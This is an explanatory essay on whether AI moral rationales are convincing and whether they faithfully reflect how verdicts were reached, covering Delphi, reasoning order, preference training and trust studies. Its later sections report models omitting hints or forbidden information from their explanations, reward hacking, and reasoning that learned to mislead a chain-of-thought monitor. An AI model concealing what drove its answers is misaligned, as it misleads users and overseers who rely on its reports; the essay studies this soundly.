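# Explanations of AI Moral Judgements: Plausibility, Faithfulness and Trust

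## What a stated reason can and cannot show

When people ask AI systems moral questions, the systems usually give a judgement and some reasons for it. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of human writing. A reader may want to know whether the reasons make a good argument, and also whether they have anything to do with how the system reached its judgement. These two questions are easy to confuse because the same few sentences seem to answer both.

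Suppose an employee finds out that a colleague falsified an expense claim to pay for a child's medicine, and she asks a chatbot whether she should report him. The chatbot answers yes and gives a three-sentence explanation: "The false claim took money from your employer by deception. The child's need was real, but your colleague could have asked openly for a salary advance. If you report the claim and explain the circumstances, your employer can recover the money and still be lenient."

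The "yes" is the verdict and the three sentences are the rationale. If the model wrote its reasons before the verdict, they form a chain of thought, and the verdict can depend on them, though it need not. If the model gave its verdict first, the reasons are a post-hoc explanation. They cannot have influenced the verdict, but they may still be accurate, just as a driver can correctly report afterwards why she took a certain road.

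### Convincing, accurate, both or neither

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that a reader of the rationale needs to keep apart. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. The distinction was not new, but they criticised researchers who built and tested explanation methods for blurring it, often without naming which property they had measured. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply both terms to language models that explain themselves in words. They define plausibility slightly differently, as coherence with human reasoning and understanding.

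An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the chatbot said "yes" either because of the facts of the case (the deception and the child's need), or because the employee asked "should I report him?" rather than "should I keep quiet?" and the model tends to agree with whatever the question proposes. All four combinations of the two properties are possible.

| What produced the verdict | What the rationale mentions | Plausible? | Faithful? |
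|---|---|---|---|
| The deception and the child's need | The deception and the child's need | Yes | Yes |
| The wording of the question | The deception and the child's need | Yes | No |
| The wording of the question | The wording of the question | No | Yes |
| The wording of the question | The colleague's job title | No | No |

The employee reads exactly the same text in the first two rows, so she cannot tell from the text which row describes her case. A counterfactual test might tell her. In such a test, someone changes one feature of the case, here the wording, and checks whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions that feature.

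Researchers worry most about the second row. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which sound medically sensible, and the physician accepts the prediction without further checks. But the model actually relies on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least have put her on her guard, and they write that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case in this setting.

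That is also why the third row is less bad than it looks. An employee who learned that the phrasing of her question had determined the verdict would know to disregard it. But faithful explanations can be useless for other purposes. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a student asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. A faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, but the student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, whether or not the model computed it that way. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that which property matters more depends on the use. They consider faithfulness essential in medicine, finance and law, and plausibility more important in storytelling and teaching.

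Where moral advice falls on that scale depends on how the person uses it. The employee about to act on the verdict is in the physician's position, while someone who only wants to think through what matters in such cases is closer to the student.

People who rate a rationale are judging its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot judge its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness on the model itself, for example by altering its input. An explanation is also an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will nearly always find some input on which it departs from the model's process. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that researchers can judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for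 a given task or kind of input. For the employee, three sentences that leave out most of what happened inside the model could still be faithful enough, provided they are right about whether the child's illness made a difference.

### Reasons behind a verdict and reasons for it

Philosophers use the word "reason" in two senses, which correspond to the two questions at the start. An explaining reason is a consideration that produced the verdict. A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the verdict, whether or not it produced the verdict. The fact that the colleague deceived his employer is a justifying reason for reporting him. If the phrasing of the question tipped the model towards "yes", the phrasing is an explaining reason but not a justifying one. A consideration can be both, as in the first row of the table.

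Faithfulness concerns explaining reasons only. A faithful rationale may contain a terrible argument, and the employee may do well to consider a good argument even if the rationale is unfaithful. It is disputed whether a good argument is enough when it had no part in the verdict. Plausibility doesn't guarantee justification either, because people often find bad arguments convincing. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the usual preference training, which pushes language models towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer, makes this more likely. Raters reward what sounds coherent to them, so the models are in effect trained for plausibility.

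Trust, trustworthiness and reliance also need to be separated. Trust is an attitude the employee may or may not have towards the chatbot. The chatbot is trustworthy if its verdicts on questions like hers deserve acceptance. Reliance is how far her own judgement or action follows its advice, and she might follow advice she does not much trust because she has nobody else to ask. Her trust is calibrated if it is high where the chatbot deserves it and low where it does not. A better-written post-hoc explanation can raise her trust without changing how trustworthy the verdict is.

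Calibrated trust does not require faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights the parts of a text it supposedly relied on. It highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users believe the better-looking explanations, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every explanation is false. This works only because the explanation's appearance depends on whether the answer is correct, and a developer can establish that link only by comparing the system's answers with known correct answers.

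### When there is no answer key

That comparison is trivial in arithmetic. It takes longer in diagnosis, but each patient either develops epilepsy or does not, and after enough patients the model has a track record. No outcome settles the expense claim in this way. If the employer dismissed the colleague and the child went without medicine, some people would conclude that reporting him was wrong. Others would reply that the employee was right to report him and that the employer should not have dismissed him.

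Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, describe such situations as reasonable pluralism, where reasonable people may disagree and there is often no single correct answer. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 (75%), the researchers scored verdicts against a reference standard, such as the majority view of paid annotators or the judgement of experts. Only ten papers tested whether a verdict fell within the range a reasonable person could accept.

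Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the reference standards themselves. They recall a contest in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very near the true weight, which someone could check. They argue that moral questions have no answer that can be checked this way, and that an average of moral opinions may only record a prejudice that most people share, such as hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

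Some moral questions still have clear answers. Nearly everyone agrees that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, and a system that misjudges it is unreliable whatever reasons it gives. But a good record on easy cases is weak evidence that a system will judge a hard one well, and people want advice on the hard ones. In a hard case, the employee may have nothing to inspect except the rationale.

The employee can judge for herself how much deception and a sick child ought to weigh, whereas a patient usually cannot assess a claim about serotonin. But she cannot see whether either consideration affected the model's answer. The lack of an answer key matters less here, because faithfulness is a relation between the rationale and the model and does not depend on whether the answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human-provided correct answers out of faithfulness tests, since a wrong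 output needs a faithful explanation just as much as a right one does. Two people who disagree about the colleague could still agree that the rationale misreports what produced the "yes".

### Delphi: verdicts without reasons

The first machine moral verdicts to attract wide public attention came with almost no reasons. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that took a short description of an act and returned a judgement in a few words. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe building it from UNICORN, a language model specialised in common-sense questions, which they trained further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations assembled from existing datasets. Delphi answered "it's wrong" to "killing a bear", "it's okay" to killing one to save a child, and "it's wrong" to killing one to please a child. The public demonstration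 received more than four million queries.

Delphi matched the annotators' labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compare this with 60.2% to 79.5% for general-purpose language models given no examples. They report that the annotators were primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

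Delphi's verdicts contained traces of a reason, since "it's dangerous" and "it's rude" name different kinds of fault. But Delphi had learned to predict these words as part of the verdict, and for about a sixth of the training examples in this format, the researchers had supplied the wording themselves, mostly based on a good-or-bad label. Anyone who wanted to know what a verdict was based on had to vary the question and compare the results, as many visitors did.

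Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports some of the verdicts visitors got from the site. Spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the site added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards terms with three boxes to tick. Jiang and colleagues published similar failures in a later revision of their paper. Practising drums was okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. Torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but it was okay "if others don't see it". Performing genocide was okay "if it creates jobs". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* also lists a case like the employee's among the difficult ones, stealing money to feed one's hungry children, where necessity might excuse breaking the law.

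Talat and colleagues thought such models had a more fundamental problem than bad outputs, and called them unsafe at any accuracy. In an early version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), they pointed out that Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first looks like medical advice and the second like a religious rule, but Delphi gave no rationale, so a user could not tell which kind of judgement she was getting.

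Talat and colleagues' main argument was that societies revise their moral views by arguing over them, as they did over slavery, and that to argue, people need to know which norms are being applied and whom to hold responsible. Delphi offered neither, because its verdicts recombined many crowdworkers' opinions, and no one in particular held those verdicts or could answer for them. Talat and colleagues also rejected the claim that Delphi merely described what people think. They argued that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its builders intended.

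Jiang and colleagues answered that a system can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them, as the World Values Survey has done since 1981. The comparison is not fully convincing, because a survey identifies the population that holds each opinion, while Delphi's output was only "it's wrong". On the ox example, they observed that someone who believes in objective moral truth could expect averaged judgements to approach it, as averaged guesses approach the number of marbles in a jar. They declined to say whether this view was right.

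Talat and colleagues also objected that conflicting judgements cannot yield a coherent moral standard. Delphi's developers replied that moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, adjusting each in the light of the other (a method called reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls made standard). This is a fair defence of the research programme but a weaker one of the verdicts Delphi returned, since, as its developers conceded, Delphi did not resolve its inconsistencies in this way. The two sides differed little on practical use. Delphi's developers said that nobody should treat it as a moral authority or a source of ethical advice, and they repeated in the journal version that it is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

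The revised paper lists among its open questions whether researchers could elicit explanations that make the model's decisions "traceable and accountable". The 2025 version partly answers this with a hybrid system that produces a readable graph. The system splits a description into parts and paraphrases, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and adds verdicts from ten hand-written moral rules such as "do not kill". It then marks where these contradict one another and computes the final verdict that fits them best. For "mass genocide for greater good", the graph shows that achieving a greater good counted as positive, genocide counted as negative, and the final verdict was negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of deliberately difficult queries and fell by 2.0% on the ordinary test set. The graph shows what went into the last step but does not explain any of Delphi's own verdicts.

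In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 33 of the 69 papers (48%) elicit a justification along with the verdict, and papers from 2023 onwards assess justifications more often than earlier ones. A rationale gives critics something specific to dispute, which Delphi's users lacked. But if the rationale is unfaithful, critics can refute every sentence of it without addressing what produced the verdict.

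## How a language model comes to give reasons for a moral verdict

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes each token from the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever it has written so far, so a rationale can influence a verdict only if the model writes the rationale first.

### Three orders of writing

If the chatbot gives its reasons first when it answers the employee's question about the falsified expense claim, it draws a rationale *r* from p(*r* | *q*), the probabilities it assigns to possible rationales given the question *q*. It then draws the verdict *v* from p(*v* | *q*, *r*). The text from which it computes "yes" now includes the sentences about the deception and the salary advance. Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so another run might open with the sick child and end in "no".

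If the chatbot gives its verdict first, it draws *v* from p(*v* | *q*) and then *r* from p(*r* | *q*, *v*). The same applies when the employee gets a one-word answer and asks "why?" in her next message. The model then writes reasons for a "yes" that is already in the text. These reasons can still be accurate, because the model has access to much of what it computed from the question.

Reasoning models write a long deliberation before they answer, and the verdict can depend on it. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The answer often includes its own short rationale, so someone who reads only the answer may be reading a post-hoc explanation, even though the model deliberated beforehand.

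Someone who reads only a model's answer can easily miss an influence that its deliberation mentions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Only the deliberation mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, both did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The share mentioning it only in the deliberation ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. These figures are rough, because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", and a deliberation of several thousand tokens has more chances to contain one than the answer does. The questions were also factual rather than moral.

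### Whether the earlier text matters

A model may reach a decision before it writes any reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested for this in two small reasoning models that had to choose whether to use a software tool. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The classifier used only the activations from just before the deliberation began, and it predicted the choice with a score above 0.9 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for both models on both sets of test questions.

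A signal that predicts a choice may not cause it, so the researchers also shifted the activations towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test, and the deliberation often justified the reversed choice. In one case, a user asked for a song when the only available tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it could not play music. After the shift, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

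It is often obvious whether a request calls for a tool, so an early decision is not very surprising there. A moral dilemma may leave more to settle through deliberation. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to such dilemmas change when they write out their deliberation first. In one case, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting him will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers either read off the model's preferred option at once or had it deliberate first. Without deliberation, the models already favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Deliberation made honesty more likely in every model family tested, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect.

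But the arguments in the text don't fully explain the change. Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict each recommendation from the deliberation with its ending cut off. The predictions were right about 97% of the time for honest recommendations but only about 53% of the time for deceptive ones, which is no better than guessing. Many deliberations read like balanced lists of pros and cons. Asking a model to reason could also bring out the honest answer before it had written any reasoning.

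Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are unstable. When they reworded the dilemma, ran the model again or added random noise to its activations, deceptive answers changed far more often than honest ones. If they are right, deliberation works partly by giving the model more chances to switch from an unstable answer, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

The content of the reasoning seems to matter too. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports an experiment on two models that sometimes acted against their own moral judgement. Before acting, each model either considered what was at stake or did a non-moral task of the same length. This comparison separates the effect of thinking about the moral question from the effect of writing more text. Moral deliberation moved the action further towards the model's own judgement than the other task did. The result is clearer for Llama-3.1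 than for OLMo-3, which finished its reasoning within the length limit in only 8% of runs.

### Trolley problems in both orders

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the order of reasoning and deciding. They constructed 640 vignettes based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should save. In each vignette the car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save, such as a boy or an elderly man. The groups have one to five members and vary in age, gender, social status and fitness. The researchers tested 85 models, usually with five answers per vignette. They asked for reasons before the decision in one condition and after it in the other.

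A separate AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the reasoning text and labelled it with one or more of 16 rationales, which the researchers had drawn up after reading about 100 responses. They divided the rationales between two families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties, rights and rules.

| Consequentialist rationales | Deontological rationales |
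|---|---|
| Save the greatest number of lives | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save those expected to live longer | Save the more vulnerable |
| Save those who could contribute more to society | Save the disadvantaged |
| Save those who have contributed more in the past | Save the innocent before serious wrongdoers |
| Save those with more people depending on them | Follow the law |
| Save those whose survival would inspire others | Choose at random |
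| Save the stronger, who are more likely to survive | Put humans before animals |
| Save the weaker, so that everyone has a better chance | Give weight to the well-being of animals |

The metric for the rationales is called CDGAP:

CDGAP = share of consequentialist rationales − share of deontological rationales

CDGAP is +1 if all the rationales are consequentialist, −1 if all are deontological and 0 if they are evenly split. The judge listed the rationales in order of relevance, and the researchers gave the first a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. If a response appeals first to the number of lives (consequentialist) and then to equality (deontological), the weighted shares are ⅔ and ⅓, so its CDGAP is ⅔ − ⅓, or about 0.33.

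The metric for the decisions, UTILITY, covers only the vignettes in which one group is larger:

UTILITY = extra lives saved ÷ extra lives that could have been saved

"Extra" lives are the difference in size between the two groups, so a choice between saving one person and saving five involves four extra lives. Scores range from 0 for a model that always saves the smaller group to 1 for one that always saves the larger.

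| | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| CDGAP, overall | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| CDGAP, age vignettes | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| CDGAP, gender vignettes | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| CDGAP, social status vignettes | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| CDGAP, fitness vignettes | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| UTILITY, overall | 0.641 | 0.792 |

Rationales written after the decision leaned further towards consequences than those written before it, in all four categories. The reasons-first rationales were close to evenly split, with an overall average of 0.052, although Samway and colleagues describe them as mostly deontological.

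The models wrote more about consequences while saving fewer people. These results are compatible, because CDGAP also covers vignettes with groups of equal size, where the number of lives cannot decide the matter, and because a consequentialist rationale need not favour the larger group. For example, a model can give a consequentialist reason for saving one doctor rather than five criminals by citing the doctor's future contribution to society, or a deontological reason for saving the five by saying that all lives are equal. Models that appealed to equality more often before deciding also tended to save the larger group more often.

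To explain the effect of order, Samway and colleagues suggest that models asked for an immediate decision rely on associations with age, status and similar traits learned in training, and then construct a consequentialist justification. The experiment does not test this directly.

They also compared six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary models. The ordinary models gave reasons before deciding. The researchers asked the reasoning models only for a decision, and the judge classified those models' deliberations.

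| Ordinary model → reasoning model | CDGAP | UTILITY |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B, reasoning off → on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off → on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 0.74 → 0.99 |
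| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

The reasoning model saved more people in every pair, and its rationales were more consequentialist in five of the six. Both differences are barely statistically significant (p = 0.043 for UTILITY and 0.041 for CDGAP), with only six pairs. The two Qwen 3 pairs compare the same model with its reasoning mode off and on, but in the other four pairs the models also differ in training.

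Here, more consequentialist rationales were associated with more lives saved, but in the comparison of orders they were associated with fewer. CDGAP is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will choose, and Samway and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two metrics across models.

### Are reasons given first more faithful?

Samway and colleagues infer that the reasons a model gives before a decision reflect that decision more faithfully than the reasons it gives afterwards. For each rationale, they correlated how often models used it with the models' UTILITY scores. The correlations were generally much stronger when the reasons came first. They acknowledge that this cannot establish causality, and the pattern has several other possible explanations.

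More capable models had higher UTILITY, and they may also write more about equality and the number of lives. If so, the frequency of these rationales would correlate with decisions across models even if no model used them to decide.

The decisions also differed between the two orders, so the explanations being compared were not always for the same verdict. A model that always chose option A would score about 0.5 on UTILITY, and the verdict-first average of 0.641 is closer to that than the reasons-first average of 0.792. If some verdict-first decisions were arbitrary in this way, they would weaken the correlations even if the explanations of the other decisions were accurate.

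Verdicts on everyday conflicts also vary with the format of the request. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 1,200 versions of stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using different formats. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between structured formats. When the models judged the same story repeatedly in the same format, their verdicts changed in only 4–13% of cases. But the structured formats differed both in whether the verdict or the explanation came first and in where the instructions appeared, so the 67.6% does not measure the effect of the order of verdict and explanation alone.

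The AI judge is another weak point. Samway and colleagues checked it against human labels for 64 responses, eight of which a second person also labelled. Agreement was good, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and wrong labels) of 0.820 out of 1. But all 64 responses came from two models that gave their reasons before their verdicts. If the judge was less accurate on post-hoc explanations, the correlations for those explanations would be weaker for that reason alone. The prompts also differed. In the verdict-first condition, models kept writing the "Scratchpad" before the decision, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning".

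Even a perfect correlation would show only that the reasons match the decision. A model that has written that five lives outweigh one will usually save the five. But it could also write that sentence if the decision was already fixed, as it often seemed to be in the tool experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues. The deceptive recommendations in Yuan and colleagues' study also show that reasons written before a decision do not always predict it.

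When a language model writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons could have influenced the verdict, but the order alone doesn't show that they did. To find out, researchers have to change the reasons or the case and see whether the verdict changes.

### What preference training rewards

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually put it through preference training. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that it is more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

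The reward model calculates its score from the question and the answer, which may contain a rationale and a verdict, but not from the process that produced the verdict. Suppose two chatbots write the same three sentences about the expense claim, one because of the deception and the other because of how the employee phrased her question. They get the same score. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the aims of such training could therefore conflict with faithfulness, though they do not test this.

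The conflict is clearest when the true explanation would displease a rater. "I said yes because you asked whether you should report him" would probably score badly, even if it were accurate. A chatbot could score better by changing what it relies on, or by leaving out the admission.

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested a small language model on two tasks. In one, the prompt contained the solution to a maths problem, and the model was told to solve the problem without using it. In the other, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned an occupation, and was told not to rely on gender stereotypes. To find out whether the model used the forbidden information, the researchers compared its answers with and without that information.

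They first generated 16 answers to each maths problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This raised accuracy from 75.2% with a single answer to 93.6%, while the share of answers that mentioned using the supplied solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The model still did much better with the solutions in the prompt than without them, so it was using them, though its answers rarely mentioned this.

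The researchers then trained the model on the reward model's preferences. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present, and did not mention using it. In the pronoun setting, training with one reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%, while training with another left it almost unchanged at 13.2%. In the maths setting, the share rose only from 24.8% to 25.7% or 27.2%. These figures are for the model's single most likely answer to each question. When the researchers took the majority of 16 answers instead, the share in the maths setting rose more, from about 27% to 34%.

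So preference training can make explanations less faithful, but the size of the effect depends on the task and the reward model. The researchers also tried adding a sentence disclosing the use of the forbidden information whenever removing that information had changed the answer. This allowed the reward model to penalise the hidden influence, and training with it reduced the 20.8% to 10.7%, which suggests that the reward model's lack of this information was an important part of the problem. Neither task involved a moral verdict, but the pronoun task comes close, because the model can be rewarded for hiding its use of a stereotype as well as for not using one.

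Preference training can also improve faithfulness as a side effect. If it makes a chatbot give more weight to the child's illness, a rationale that mentions the illness becomes more accurate even if its wording stays the same. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after preference training. The verdicts changed, with UTILITY rising in all four models. The rationales changed too, with CDGAP falling in the three larger models and rising in the smallest. These results do not show whether verdicts and rationales were more closely connected afterwards. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that such training teaches models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way, but acknowledges that its evidence is correlational.

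### Rewarding the reasoning or leaving it alone

Developers can train a reasoning model by rewarding only its final answer. This training does not reward the model for deliberation that pleases people, but it does not directly reward accurate reporting either. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this kind of training improved faithfulness at first, but the gains soon levelled off. When the models used hints, they disclosed them in well under 20% of cases.

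Young suggests that answer-only rewards may explain why models mention a hint in the deliberation and then omit it from the answer. The hint helps the model reach the rewarded answer, but mentioning it to the user might look suspicious. This is a hypothesis, since the study compared finished models and did not vary their training. The explanation also seems incomplete, because a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct would not penalise a model for mentioning the hint. The pressure to omit it would have to come from some preference about how answers should read.

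When a moral question has no agreed answer, developers cannot reward a model for correctness as they do in maths. A reward based only on the model's answer would have to depend on whether that answer agrees with raters or some other reference standard.

Developers could instead reward the reasoning itself, but the grader normally has only the text to judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded for individual steps can learn to write steps that look logical but have no effect on the answer. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor checked the chain of thought during training and the models learned to write reasoning that misled it.

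A well-intentioned developer of a moral adviser could run into this problem by penalising every deliberation that cites a person's social status as a reason for saving them. The model may then stop giving weight to status, or it may only stop mentioning it, and its deliberations could look the same in either case.

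## How convincing people find AI moral rationales

If preference training rewards answers that raters like, people should find AI moral rationales convincing. Several research teams have tested this by showing people moral arguments or advice and asking how good they are, or whether a person or a machine wrote them. All of these studies measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because the participants saw only text and the researchers did not investigate what had led the model to its verdict. The studies also used older models, released between 2022 and 2024.

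### Ratings without a name attached

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared students' moral explanations with GPT-4's. They used ten short scenarios from earlier research, five describing moral wrongs, such as holding someone at gunpoint, and five describing breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. For each scenario, they kept the answer that trained raters ranked highest. They asked GPT-4 the same question and used its first answer.

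A representative sample of 286 US adults then read the ten pairs of answers, without knowing that a computer had written half of them. They compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities and could state no preference. They found GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, agreed with them more, and thought their author was a better person. The answers did not differ significantly in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed.

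The overall effect was large by the usual standards (r = 0.64) because people favoured GPT-4 consistently, but their preference was slight. On a scale from −10 (the student's answer is better in every pair) to 10 (GPT-4's is), the median overall score was 1.4. On trustworthiness, the average score was 1.54, so people typically preferred GPT-4's answer in only one or two more of the ten pairs than they preferred the student's.

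*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the public and with a professional ethicist in two studies, both described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 US adults rated explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those by members of the public. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored higher than Appiah on every measure except nuance, where the two did not differ significantly. The preprint's title said that GPT-4o "outperforms" the expert, but the published version is more cautious. Its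 title uses "rivals", and it reports that readers found GPT-4o's advice only "slightly more" moral and trustworthy.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, caution that some of the columns in that comparison may have been in GPT-4o's training data, and that lay readers may miss flaws an expert would notice. In their own pilot study, run at the Wharton School in autumn 2023, they used GPT-4 and 20 Ethicist dilemmas published after the model's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that their styles would be similar. The readers were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and 17 respondents from a panel of academics and clergy with experience in ethics.

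Some readers rated the usefulness of individual pieces of advice from 1 to 7 without knowing the source. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (d = 0.08), a difference that could easily be chance. Other readers saw both pieces of advice and picked the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall (59.6% among online participants, 55.5% among experts and 51.3% among MBA students). Only the online group differed significantly from an even split. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is too uncertain to rule out a clear preference for either side.

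### Guessing which text came from a machine

After the blind ratings, Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant was right seven times out of ten, and 80.1% were right more than half the time (r = 0.74). When asked what differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's answers may have stood out partly because participants thought they were better.

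*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) asked people to guess the source of each answer and say whether they agreed with it. Qian works at Google DeepMind. The paper appeared in August 2026, but participants judged the answers in early 2024, and the models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two versions of GPT-3.5 from 2022.

The researchers took 60 scenarios from earlier moral psychology research. Some involved no moral question, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a justification, and the researchers ran each model 30 times on the same set. A separate group of 230 people, mostly in the UK, then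 judged about 45 answers each and earned a small bonus for each answer whose source they identified correctly.

These participants were right 64% of the time when the machine answers came from text-davinci-002 and 71% when they came from text-davinci-003, so the newer model was easier to spot. It tended to repeat the question's wording ("it is not appropriate to...") and write pedantically. Participants also took formal connecting words such as "additionally" as a sign of a machine.

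The agreement scores are quite different when the answers are sorted by who wrote them than when they are sorted by who participants thought wrote them. The table covers both original sets of answers, and d is again the difference measured in standard deviations.

| Type of scenario | Sorted by actual source | Sorted by believed source |
|---|---|---|
| No moral question | More agreement with humans (d = 0.58) | More agreement with "humans" (d = 0.67) |
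| Impersonal dilemma | No significant difference (d = 0.19) | More agreement with "humans" (d = 0.31) |
| Personal dilemma | More agreement with AI (d = 0.49) | More agreement with "humans" (d = 0.50) |

In the personal dilemmas, people agreed more with the machine's answers, and also more with the answers they believed a person had written. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, in which people accept a machine's reasoning but credit it to a human. But participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer were not randomly assigned, so disliking an answer may also have led people to conclude that a machine wrote it.

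The agreement score combines agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification. In the personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 was even more reluctant than the human respondents to approve of harming someone, and it was the only model whose answers people significantly preferred. They may have preferred those answers more for the verdicts than for the reasons.

### When readers know the source

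In their main study, Meincke and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of a text changes how people judge it. They split 642 online participants into three groups and controlled who saw which label. Each participant considered five of the 20 dilemmas, and the advice again came from GPT-4 and Appiah.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
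| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | The more useful advice | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | The more useful advice | 53.7% |

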